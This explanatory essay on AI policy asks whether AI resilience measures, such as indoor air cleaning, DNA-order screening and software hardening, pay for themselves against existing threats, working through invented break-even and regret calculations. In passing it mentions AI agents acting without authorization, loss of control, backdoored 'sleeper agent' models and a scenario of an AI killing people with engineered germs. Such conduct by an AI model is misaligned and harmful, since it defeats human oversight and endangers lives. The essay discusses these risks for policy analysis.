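# Justifying AI Resilience Measures by Their Payoff Against Present Non-AI Threats

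## What does it mean for an AI defence to pay off against threats that already exist?

An AI resilience measure, or AI defence, is a step taken outside AI models to limit the harm when people misuse AI or an AI system fails. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping backups offline so that a hospital can rebuild its computers after an attack. Such measures would have some value even without advanced AI, because diseases jump from animals to people, criminals break into networks, and faulty updates take down airlines' computers. A defence that reduces these losses returns part of its cost even if no AI-enabled attack ever comes, so its advocates call it "low-regret". The appeal is as much political as economic, because someone who expects catastrophe from AI and someone who finds that fear overblown could vote for the same budget for different reasons. How far they could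 agree depends on what "paying off" means, and much of the vocabulary for that question comes from climate policy.

### Old harms and new ones

The argument mainly concerns help with biological attacks, automated hacking, fraud, and AI systems that act without authorization. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover all four in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They find that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not exclude that the models would help novices make weapons. It is hard to assess how much physical obstacles still hold attackers back. AI systems also find flaws in software and write malicious code, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use them. It is an open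 question whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Scams and blackmail with AI-generated content are well documented, but nobody has systematic data on how common they are.

The last of the four harms comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little human oversight, so people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. The most extreme case is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and the evidence on agents has become outdated fastest.

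A present non-AI threat is a source of loss that exists without advanced AI, such as ordinary crime, natural disease or technical accidents. A novel AI threat is a harm that arises, or becomes serious, only because of advanced AI. Each of the four harms includes threats of both kinds. For example, swindlers wrote persuasive letters long before there were language models, but a system that writes a different persuasive letter to every pensioner in a country would be a novel threat. Most of these harms have precedents, and even the runaway agent has a distant one in the computer worm.

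### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible responses into two kinds. Some change which AI capabilities exist or who gets them, as when developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its outputs, or release it in stages. Others, called adaptation, adjust the rest of society so that a given capability, spread to a given extent, does less harm. The distinction comes from climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions at the source and adaptation deals with the warming that happens anyway.

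They give three reasons for not relying only on controlling the models. First, training gets cheaper, so more people can build a capable system. By one estimate, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail, because users find ways around them and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove them cheaply. Third, restrictions limit good uses as well as bad ones, so a model without virology knowledge is less help to a student or a vaccine researcher. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account by Bernardi, makes a comparison with cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars were not getting slower. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits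 and campaigns against drink-driving accounted for much of the decline.

Bernardi and colleagues picture harm as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Adaptation can act on any of the last three links, which gives three kinds of measure:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly.
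- Defence accepts that the use will happen and reduces the chance that it succeeds.
- Remedy accepts that it has succeeded and reduces the damage that follows.

Their example is spear phishing, fraudulent email tailored to one recipient, which a criminal uses to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff, flag suspect messages and let only a few people open the most sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them (remedy). All of these would work just as well against an email that a person had typed. Bernardi and colleagues do not draw the economic conclusion, and they say plainly that they are not judging the merits of the measures they list, but the co-benefit argument starts from this observation.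 (Outside their framework people tend to call all three kinds "defences", and an "AI defence" that pays off may belong to any of them.)

Definitions of "resilience" differ. Bernardi and colleagues define it as a society's capacity to adapt by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Bengio and colleagues define it more broadly as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Against hacking, multi-factor authentication helps a firm resist, splitting its network into sealed segments helps it absorb an intrusion, offline backups help it recover, and incident reporting helps it adapt. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension in such definitions between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and transforming it into something different. These differences matter little for judging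 payoff, which depends on which losses a measure reduces and by how much.

Bengio and colleagues also caution that the examples in their catalogue of measures come from precedents that did not involve AI, and that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures would work against AI-enabled harm. This is a serious gap for a policy justified by the AI threat, but it matters much less for one justified by present non-AI threats, because the precedents are evidence of how well the measures work against those threats.

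### What climate policy means by "no regrets"

A co-benefit is a gain from a measure other than the one it was proposed for. For an AI defence, that means protection against present non-AI threats. In the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, *Ancillary Benefits and Costs and Co-benefits and Costs* reserves "co-benefits" for gains that policymakers had in view from the start, and calls later side effects "ancillary". It also notes that to someone whose aim is clean air, the reduction in greenhouse gases is the side benefit. A health ministry could likewise regard protection against an engineered pandemic as a side benefit of its influenza programme. Which gain is called the side benefit depends on a person's aims, but the total gain is the same.

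The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, another section of the 2001 report, gives the central definition. A no-regrets option is a way of cutting emissions whose direct and indirect benefits at least offset its cost. By convention, those benefits exclude the climate damage avoided, even though avoiding that damage is why the measure was proposed. The exclusion makes the label useful because if insulation pays for itself in saved fuel, a person who doubts every climate model still has a reason to buy it. NAB, Vanuatu's advisory board on climate change, reports that such options are also called "measures worth doing anyway". The United States government for a time had a "no regrets" climate policy.

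In the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001), half of the emission reductions that looked possible by 2020 fell into this class because their energy savings exceeded their direct costs. In buildings, most of the possible reductions did. The other half had a net direct cost of up to $100 per tonne of carbon equivalent. The panel listed both halves as options, so it used the convention to classify measures without ruling out those with a net cost.

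The co-benefit test applies this convention to AI. It leaves out avoided AI-enabled harm instead of avoided climate damage, and counts fewer infections or ransom payments instead of saved fuel. A defence passes if its benefits against present non-AI threats alone cover its cost.

In principle, the sums should count every cost and benefit, including effects on third parties. But the IPCC conceded in 2001 that most studies left out some external costs and some of the costs of putting a policy into effect, and its *Market efficiency* (2007) made the same criticism. An option can therefore look free because nobody has counted the cost of getting people to adopt it.

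The other difficulty concerns the baseline, the assumed course of events without the measure. If an economy already uses its resources as well as it can, any cut in emissions must cost something, so no-regrets options cannot exist. Economists who modelled whole economies from the top down assumed this and always found a positive cost, while engineers who built up their estimates from individual technologies, such as boilers and motors, assumed some waste and found savings. The IPCC concluded that a no-regrets option requires some failure of markets or institutions, such as missing information, distorted prices or poor regulation, that a policy can correct at a cost lower than the benefit.

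Anyone who claims that an AI defence would pay for itself needs to explain why nobody has bought it already. Often there is a reasonable explanation. Bengio and colleagues observe that the benefits of resilience are spread across many parties, so each party invests too little. For example, a landlord who improves a building's ventilation pays the whole bill, while the benefit goes to the tenants and the people they would otherwise have infected. If there is no such explanation, it is more likely that somebody has underestimated the cost.

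### Regret, and two uses of one test

The IPCC also mentioned a broader definition, but noted that the literature on cutting emissions had not adopted it. Under this definition, a no-regrets policy must also not rule out even better outcomes, for instance by locking a country into one technology. Suppose a city refits its schools with a ventilation system that cannot take better filters later. The refit could easily be better than doing nothing but still rule out a better system, in which case it would meet only the narrower definition. ClimateXChange's *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions* similarly requires that a no-regret action involve no hard trade-offs with other policy goals. "No-regret" usually has the narrower meaning that a measure is at least as good as doing nothing, whatever happens.

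"Low-regret" is weaker still, meaning that the worst outcome is a small loss. *Identifying adaptation options* (2007), the UK Climate Impacts Programme's guidance for organisations preparing for a changed climate, uses examples to distinguish it from "no-regrets". Repairing leaky water mains is no-regrets, since the water is worth saving in today's climate. Building extra drainage capacity into a new housing estate is low-regrets because it costs little and may be worth a great deal if rainfall increases, though the money is lost if it does not. The water main is a closer model for AI defences than the IPCC's example of insulation. Insulation saves fuel, which is a separate benefit from a stable climate, whereas a repaired water main helps with both today's droughts and worse ones later, much as a spam filter stops messages from both people and machines.

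The debate about AI blurs the difference between policies that help in every future and policies that cover their cost in every future. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses "no regret" for policies that will help regardless of the future of AI, such as early warning systems, more research on AI risks and protection for whistleblowers. But a very expensive policy could help a little in every future without covering its cost.

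The test can be treated as sufficient or as required, and the two uses should be kept separate. When the test is sufficient, passing it is reason enough to adopt a defence, but failing it doesn't rule the defence out. When it is required, a defence that fails should not be adopted. The sufficient use lets people who disagree about AI act together on the measures that pass while they continue to argue about the others. The required use in effect lets people who give the AI threat no weight decide, because it rules out a failing defence however probable the threat is.

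### Clean air, and an organism without relatives

Suppose a city cleans the air in its schools, offices and clinics by bringing in more outdoor air, filtering recirculated air, or disinfecting it with ultraviolet light. Influenza returns every winter, so the benefit starts in the first year. The same equipment would also slow a pandemic caused by a new virus from animals, and it would work against a pathogen that somebody engineered with the help of AI and released, provided that pathogen travels through the air. A filter traps particles by their physical properties, which do not depend on whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

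Under the co-benefit test, the city may count the benefits of protection against influenza and the natural pandemic, but not against the engineered one. If those benefits cover the cost, the city can go ahead without anyone having to form a view about AI. If they cover only part of it, the test leaves the decision open when passing is sufficient but not required, and rules the measure out when passing is required, even though the remaining cost might be a modest price for protection against a deliberate attack.

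A medicine against a laboratory-made microbe with no natural counterpart would not help people with influenza or people in a natural pandemic. Its whole value lies in an outbreak of that microbe, which the test leaves out, so it fails the test however high the estimated danger. *Adaptation in the UK*, a study of four areas that include flooding and food, calls options "high-regrets" when their benefits depend strongly on uncertain future states of the climate, and the medicine is the equivalent for AI.

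The contrast also shows the limits of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that whatever defences society takes against existing bioterrorism will also be effective against the AI-enabled kind. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that an attacker still has to procure materials, get access to specialized equipment and apply know-how that is hard to write down, and that measures aimed at those steps help whether or not the risk comes from AI. This is convincing when AI makes familiar attacks easier, but it holds only in part against an unfamiliar organism. Controls on materials and equipment would still hinder the attacker, but the hospital's existing drugs and vaccines might not work.

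It remains unclear what the test excludes, and whether the medicine is a rare exception or represents a whole class of defences, perhaps including some that matter most. It is also unclear how much the verdict depends on what the city counts. The city may or may not be entitled to include a pandemic that comes once in several generations, or infections that a better vaccine would have prevented anyway, and clean air could pass or fail depending on whether these are included.

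## Who argues for AI defences on these grounds, and what do they claim?

People and organisations that agree on little else argue that some AI defences are worth building whatever AI turns out to do. They include two computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy over decades, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, a former OpenAI board member, and a founder of a cryptocurrency platform who worries about superintelligent AI. Few of them apply the co-benefit test in its strict form. They usually ask only whether a measure would still help if AI developed slowly or if one particular danger never appeared, which is an easier condition to meet.

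### Policies for people who disagree about AI

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect evidence to settle the disagreement between people who think AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and people who expect a superintelligence that humans may fail to control. Measures against one danger can worsen the other. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate economic power. Releasing models openly spreads that power but makes a superintelligence harder to contain. They conclude that a compromise between the two views is unlikely to work.

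They also reject the economist's usual method of multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and picking the policy with the best total. A well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, like the accident figures an insurer uses to price car policies, or an exact model, like the rules and odds of poker. Neither exists for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They propose two principles instead. Robustness means preferring policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept, and avoiding limits on freedom that some of them could reasonably reject. Paying for defences fits value pluralism better than requiring a licence to build a model.

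Robustness doesn't tell a government how much to spend, though, and the objection to probabilities is much weaker for present non-AI threats. Health services have decades of influenza records and insurers have files of ransomware claims, so estimating these risks is more like estimating the risk of car accidents than the risk from a superintelligence. The co-benefit test is therefore a form of cost-benefit analysis that could survive much of their criticism, although they don't propose it. It would be harder to defend for severe pandemics, which are rare.

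Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- Strengthening society in general, for instance by protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- Laying the groundwork for good policy, with research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical staff in government and public education about AI.
- Taking direct steps such as early warning systems, defences against identified AI risks, incentives for defenders to use AI, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
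- Spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through open models, competition, and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" and hope that people on both sides can agree on them. The fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue it, but cautiously and ready to change course.

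Much of what they call "no regret" would be pointless without advanced AI, so it would fail the co-benefit test. For example, a rule requiring AI developers to disclose their safety tests does nothing to prevent influenza or burglary.

They come closest to the test when they discuss misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a thief will send it, so they place the main defence in mail filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. Engineers developed these over decades against human attackers. They go further on bioterrorism, denying that it is any more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online.

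Narayanan and Kapoor would be pleased if fear of AI finally persuaded governments to fix their long neglect of pandemic prevention, but they think it would be highly counterproductive to recast existing risks as AI risks and then give priority to AI-specific measures. A government that regarded bioterrorism as an AI problem might restrict chatbots but leave the trade in dangerous materials unchanged. This warning also applies to the co-benefit argument, which attaches an AI label to ventilation and backups. The label is harmless if it only adds money to a programme that was already a good choice, but it could do harm if officials start choosing programmes by how closely they relate to AI.

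### Resilience compared with restriction

In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They compare resilience with restriction, not with doing nothing. They expect a government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability scarce to need ever more control over research and publication, because openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Resilience could cost less than such controls and still not reduce present threats enough to justify the expense.

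Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence is the fuzzer, a program that throws large amounts of unexpected input at software to find flaws. Fuzzers and similar tools have long been better at finding flaws than unaided people, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most because they have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk.

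They say that resilience, unlike restrictions, imposes no costs on AI companies. But others would still have to pay, including, in their own examples, hospitals that harden their networks and firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

They give a political explanation for why governments have not already acted. Resilience needs legislators, agencies and private operators to cooperate over years, and the United States has accumulated many points at which someone can block action. Restricting AI companies is simpler, since the executive can often do it alone, and it feels fair because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. The IPCC thought a no-regrets option requires this kind of institutional failure. The failure also casts doubt on the price, because a government that struggles to coordinate will probably spend more on the programme and get less from it.

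Narayanan and Kapoor treat benefits against present non-AI threats mainly as a way to win agreement. They don't require a measure to have such benefits, since they would also support research and transparency rules that only matter because of AI.

### Low cost or clear benefits

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that promotes innovation, comes closer to a formal rule. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. The institute's report, published in August, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards such automation. It is less sure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous the result would be. It therefore recommends 23 preparatory steps and sets five criteria that any such step should meet:

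1. It targets only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not set up a new regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

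Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, present the same list to a wider audience under the "low-regret" label.

A measure can meet the payoff criterion by being cheap, even if it has no use beyond its original purpose, which fits the usual meaning of "low-regret". An expensive measure can meet it by bringing clear benefits, and the wording does not require these to exceed the cost. The report's executive summary is stricter in one respect, because it requires a measure to have some upside even if the danger proves unlikely, so cheapness alone would not be enough.

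The institute does not say which half of the criterion each recommendation meets. Its reasons suggest the following division, though some recommendations could fit either half.

| Area | Recommendations | Likely half | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about automated AI research | 1–2 | Low cost | Rival companies probably know most of the industry-wide technical information already |
| Government expertise and intelligence | 3–5 | Clear benefits | Officials would understand and handle many AI risks better |
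| Risk guidelines | 6 | Low cost | The planning commits nobody to carrying it out |
| Technology to verify how others use AI chips | 7–12 | Mostly low cost | Much of the work is prototypes and prizes |
| Cyber and biological resilience | 13–14 | Clear benefits | Software would have fewer flaws and outbreaks would come to light sooner |
| Extending the US lead in AI | 15–21 | Clear benefits | National security, electricity supply, payments to towns that host data centres |
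| International cooperation | 22–23 | Low cost | The steps are mainly talks and shared guidelines |

The "clear benefits" vary widely. Better government expertise helps against other AI risks, and tighter export controls on chips serve competition with China. Only the two resilience recommendations mainly address losses that criminals, accidents and natural disease already cause, so they have the best claim to pass the co-benefit test. "Low cost" is also disputable. The institute estimates that an ideal cluster of AI hardware for testing verification methods might cost tens of millions of dollars. That is little for a government, but anyone who expects there will be no agreement to verify would see it as waste.

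The institute wants AI tools to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. It also proposes translating hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of memory error, and expects this to save billions in cybersecurity costs. Its biological proposals include mandatory screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of respirators, large trials of air-cleaning technologies, and $80 million a year for an early-warning system. The system would sequence genetic material in samples from travellers, sewage and clinics, so it could detect germs that nobody was looking for. Some of the institute's proposals are still specific to AI, such as work against "sleeper agents", AI models that behave harmfully when something triggers them.

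The institute's reasons for biological resilience rely on AI more than the measures do. It accepts that, as of mid-2025, the measured help AI gave novices was not significant. It still argues for building defences now, because they take time to build and it expects AI to help attackers more than defenders. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and physical infrastructure. The institute adds that a more resilient society could let AI research go further before anyone needed to slow it, a benefit that would appeal to people who dislike regulation.

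One of the institute's biosecurity staff, who blogs as oliviahelens and helped write the biological proposals, makes the argument from agreement more directly. She writes that most of the necessary steps are cheap by national security standards, have strong support in both parties, and will make the future safer however AI develops. These are good reasons to expect the proposals to pass Congress, but they don't show that the proposals would be worth their cost.

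The institute says that any near-term intervention should meet all five criteria, so it requires present payoff, except from cheap measures. This requirement applies only to preparation. If automated research crossed a danger threshold that officials had set in advance, the institute would consider shifting researchers and computing power away from it, which could be very costly if the alarm were false.

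### Building defences before a capability spreads

A measure that helps against present threats is worth having this year or in ten years, so the co-benefit argument sets no deadline. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, supplies one in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming laptop within a couple of years, so keeping a fixed capability away from terrorists would mean watching more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

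Toner's alternative is to use the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments then know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help critical infrastructure operators rework their security, plan for recovery from a major attack, stockpile protective equipment, and invest in a universal influenza vaccine and antivirals that work against many viruses. She calls these ideas a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

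Many of these measures would have obvious uses without AI, but Toner selects them by forecasting what AI will soon let attackers do. In her argument, a measure's present payoff is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify it. If she expected attackers to use a microbe with no natural counterpart, her reasoning could support a medicine that fails the co-benefit test. She also limits her strategy to misuse by people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hardened infrastructure to also protect against AI systems that act against their users' intentions, but Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work there.

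Toner's strategy depends on how long the buffer lasts. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open models lag the best American ones by around eight months. That may be enough for an emergency campaign to patch software, but it is very little time to develop a vaccine or refit a country's buildings. Slow defences would have to start before the forecast is clear, when it is hardest to justify them by the AI threat. Protection against influenza or the next natural pandemic could justify the early years of such a programme, although Toner doesn't make this point.

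### Ending ordinary disease, and deterring attackers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the largest claim about present payoff. His programme, "d/acc" (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), aims to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, without handing more power to central authorities. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that the tools that help people survive are closely related to those that help them thrive. For example, solar panels and batteries support economic growth and also make a town less dependent on a distant power station. Some of his examples are much more speculative. He suggests that research on how viruses persist in the body after Covid might help to solve ageing, if persistent viruses also turn out to cause Alzheimer's disease.

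*My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies the idea to biology. Buterin is replying to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030. He proposes three layers of defence. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing, so that infected people know to stay at home, by a factor of 3, and a modest strengthening of the immune system by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18, and he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20. He writes that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

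The calculation is optimistic for measles. A disease dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Common estimates for measles are 12 to 18 new infections per case when nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings that to one or below, but dividing by 10 leaves between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading among people without immunity. Influenza spreads much less easily and would die out either way. The calculation also assumes that the three layers work independently and that nearly everyone uses them. Buterin offers the factors as rough illustrations, and trials of air cleaning are a better guide to the first factor.

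He agrees that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic to deploy quickly today. But he argues that in the scenario, if AI becomes powerful enough to cover prairies with factories by 2030, other AI systems should be able to install lamps and filters by then. This is a good answer to the scenario, but it helps little in estimating what clean air would cost a city now. He also says his biological arguments don't apply to "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Such organisms are a real candidate for the organism without relatives.

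Buterin concludes that making the world less vulnerable is worth trying however the next five to ten years of AI go. This comes close to treating present payoff as a sufficient reason to build defences. But in *d/acc*, he says the most compelling criticism of his earlier work was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon to rely on defences alone. He therefore also proposes legal liability for AI harms and, if that proves too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

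Buterin also hopes that good defences would discourage an attack, because an AI already in a strong position would have much to lose if the attack partly failed. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a national strategy from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies similar reasoning to human attackers. The strategy aims to reduce an adversary's confidence that biological misuse will succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage. It defines resilience as the ability to limit the damage and recover quickly from a biological incident, "whether natural, accidental, or deliberate". The proposed national monitoring system would track sewage and sequence any genetic material found. A dedicated trust fund with multiyear money would pay for the system and release emergency funds automatically.

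This monitoring would catch natural outbreaks as well as attacks, so much of its value would be present payoff. Deterrence is a separate benefit, since natural outbreaks can't be deterred. The co-benefit test would count deterrence of terrorists who work without AI, but not any effect on those who need it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also expect the same infrastructure to strengthen American biotechnology. They use payoff beyond the AI threat as supporting evidence, but their framework doesn't require it.

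### Whether to pay for AI-specific measures now

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, begins as Narayanan and Kapoor do, with experts' disagreement about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be. RAND's researchers conclude that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy, and they reject the "wait-and-see" approach they attribute to current policy. They see resilience as a way to act without first settling the disagreement, a view shared by nearly everyone discussed here.

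The advocates disagree about measures aimed only at AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would fund transparency and research on AI risks, but they oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI scarce. Toner supports limited delays to lengthen the buffer, along with tests of how much AI models help people make biological weapons. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require developers to test advanced models for biological dangers before release. The Institute for Progress would spend at least $84 million a year on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for evaluating AI models, and more on verification.

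Part of this disagreement is about how well existing defences would work against attackers who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that whatever stops bioterrorists now would also stop those with AI, in which case strengthening existing defences is most of what's needed. The institute believes that AI removes the attackers' main obstacle but leaves the defenders' in place, in which case existing defences may need help from controls on the models themselves. Evidence about present threats can't settle this, because few, if any, attackers of this kind exist yet.

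The other part is about insurance. Technology for verifying how a rival uses its chips would be very valuable if the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, but of little use otherwise. It meets the institute's criterion as long as it is cheap. The strict co-benefit test gives no reason to buy it at all, so a sceptic could accept the whole biological and cyber programme and still refuse to pay for the first verifiable data centre.

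## How does the co-benefit test work, and when does it mislead?

A sceptic who would pay for clean air but not for a verifiable data centre is comparing two numbers. N is the benefit of a defence against present non-AI threats in an average year. C is its yearly cost, including upkeep and a share of the purchase price. The defence passes the co-benefit test if

N ≥ C

Someone who takes the AI threat seriously adds a term. Let p be the probability that the threat arises in a given year, and A the added benefit of the defence in a year when it does. The full test is then

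N + pA ≥ C

This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US federal agencies have had to carry out for their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance is not enough*. To calculate A, Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, multiply the loss from a successful attack by the share of the risk that a security measure removes by foiling or deterring attackers. They define p as the probability of a successful attack without the measure, so deterrence counts as a benefit but doesn't also lower p.

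The co-benefit test is the full test with p set to zero. As long as A isn't negative, the defence is worth at least N, so a defence that passes on N alone also passes the full test at any value of p. If N is smaller than C, the defence passes the full test only if pA makes up the difference, and the co-benefit test doesn't measure pA.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes partial identification, a general method economists have for this kind of reasoning. The method reports the range of answers that the data and some credible assumptions allow, instead of one exact prediction. Manski argues that conclusions can win wide agreement when they rest on weak assumptions but invite dispute when they rest on strong ones. Here the range runs from N, when p is 0, to N + A, when p is 1. A defence that costs more than N + A is a waste even if the AI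 threat is certain, and whether one that costs between N and N + A is worth buying depends on p.

### Three invented defences

Suppose three defences each cost 100 a year (say, in millions of dollars). The figures are invented. X, like clean air in schools, brings a large benefit every winter and a modest extra one in an AI-enabled attack. Z, like the medicine against a laboratory-made microbe, is useless until the microbe appears and then extremely valuable. Y falls between them.

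The lowest p at which a defence is worth its cost is its break-even probability. Setting N + pA equal to C and solving for p gives

p = (C − N) / A

For Y this is (100 − 60) / 1,000, or 4%, and for Z it is 100 / 4,000, or 2.5%. For X the formula gives a negative number, so X is worth buying even if the AI threat is impossible.

| Defence | Cost C | Present benefit N | Added benefit A | Break-even probability | Total benefit at p = 1% | Total benefit at p = 5% |
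|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 150 | 200 | None needed | 152 | 160 |
| Y | 100 | 60 | 1,000 | 4% | 70 | 110 |
| Z | 100 | 0 | 4,000 | 2.5% | 40 | 200 |

Only X passes the co-benefit test. If p is 1%, the test gives the right answer for all three, and a government that bought Y and Z anyway would lose 90 a year on average. If p is 5%, all three are worth buying and Z is the best of them. A government that treated passing the test as required would then give up a net gain of 110 a year, most of it from Z, while one that treated passing as sufficient would buy X and still debate Y and Z.

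A defence can also come closer to passing the test and still be a worse investment. Y recovers 60% of its cost from present threats and Z recovers nothing, but Z is justified at a lower probability of the AI threat because it does four times as much good if the threat arrives. Officials who ranked defences by N alone would fund them in the order X, Y, Z, but if the AI threat has a 5% probability, the right order is Z, X, Y.

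### Break-even probabilities in use

Counterterrorism analysts use break-even probabilities because nobody can forecast attacks reliably. Stewart and Mueller applied the method to three American defences against a repeat of the hijackings of 11 September 2001. They counted only the benefit of stopping that kind of attack, so N was zero and the break-even probability was C / A.

One measure was a light barrier that the crew unfolds across the aisle whenever the pilots open the cockpit door in flight. Fitting it to every US airliner would cost $13.5 million a year, which would be justified if the chance of an otherwise successful hijacking exceeded 0.5% a year, or one in 200 years. A programme that trains and arms pilots would break even at 2% a year. The air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers at a cost of $1.2 billion a year, would need to face more than two such hijackings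 every year to break even. Even without a precise forecast, one can conclude that the barrier is a reasonable purchase and that the marshals are hard to defend.

The same equation can be solved for effectiveness instead of probability. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) studied a proposal to require stricter travel documents at US land borders. An insurance model put the expected yearly loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, depending on the value placed on deaths and injuries. The rule would pay for itself if it cut that loss by 7% to 13%. Halving the assumed risk doubled the required cut to between 14% and 26%. They point out that such an analysis can show what a regulation needs to achieve but not whether it will.

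That caution applies strongly to AI defences, because A may be as uncertain as p but gets less attention. If Z turned out to work a quarter as well as hoped, A would fall to 1,000 and the break-even probability would rise from 2.5% to 10%. Terrorists may also respond by moving to less protected targets, as LaTourrette and Willis note, so a measure can transfer risk without reducing it. Farrow and Shapiro's *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* identifies key assumptions implicit in the US Department of Homeland Security's break-even analyses and recommends moving towards a more explicit comparison of benefits and costs.

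Even so, break-even probabilities narrow the disagreement about AI and partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of catastrophe. A buyer of Z only has to decide whether p is above or below 2.5%, so someone who puts p at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% can agree to buy Z. Someone who puts it at 0.1% will still refuse. The method can't settle that dispute, but it identifies exactly what the two sides disagree about.

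### Why the regret rule picks the defence that "no-regret" excludes

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, an outline of its research on advanced AI, uses "no-regret" for investments that societies could benefit from today whether or not a new risk materializes. The phrase suggests that the co-benefit test is based on a theory of regret. But decision theory has its own meaning of "regret", which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, and his rule gives a very different answer from the co-benefit test.

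Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe the minimax regret rule in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. The planner lists the options and the scenarios, then calculates each option's regret in each scenario, which is its cost minus the cost of the best option for that scenario. The planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rule uses no probabilities.

Suppose the government can afford at most one of the three defences, and consider a year with the AI threat and a year without it. The net benefit is the total benefit minus the cost of 100.

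| Choice | Net benefit without AI threat | Net benefit with AI threat | Regret without AI threat | Regret with AI threat | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 250 | 0 | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Y | −40 | 960 | 90 | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Z | −100 | 3,900 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3,900 | 3,900 |

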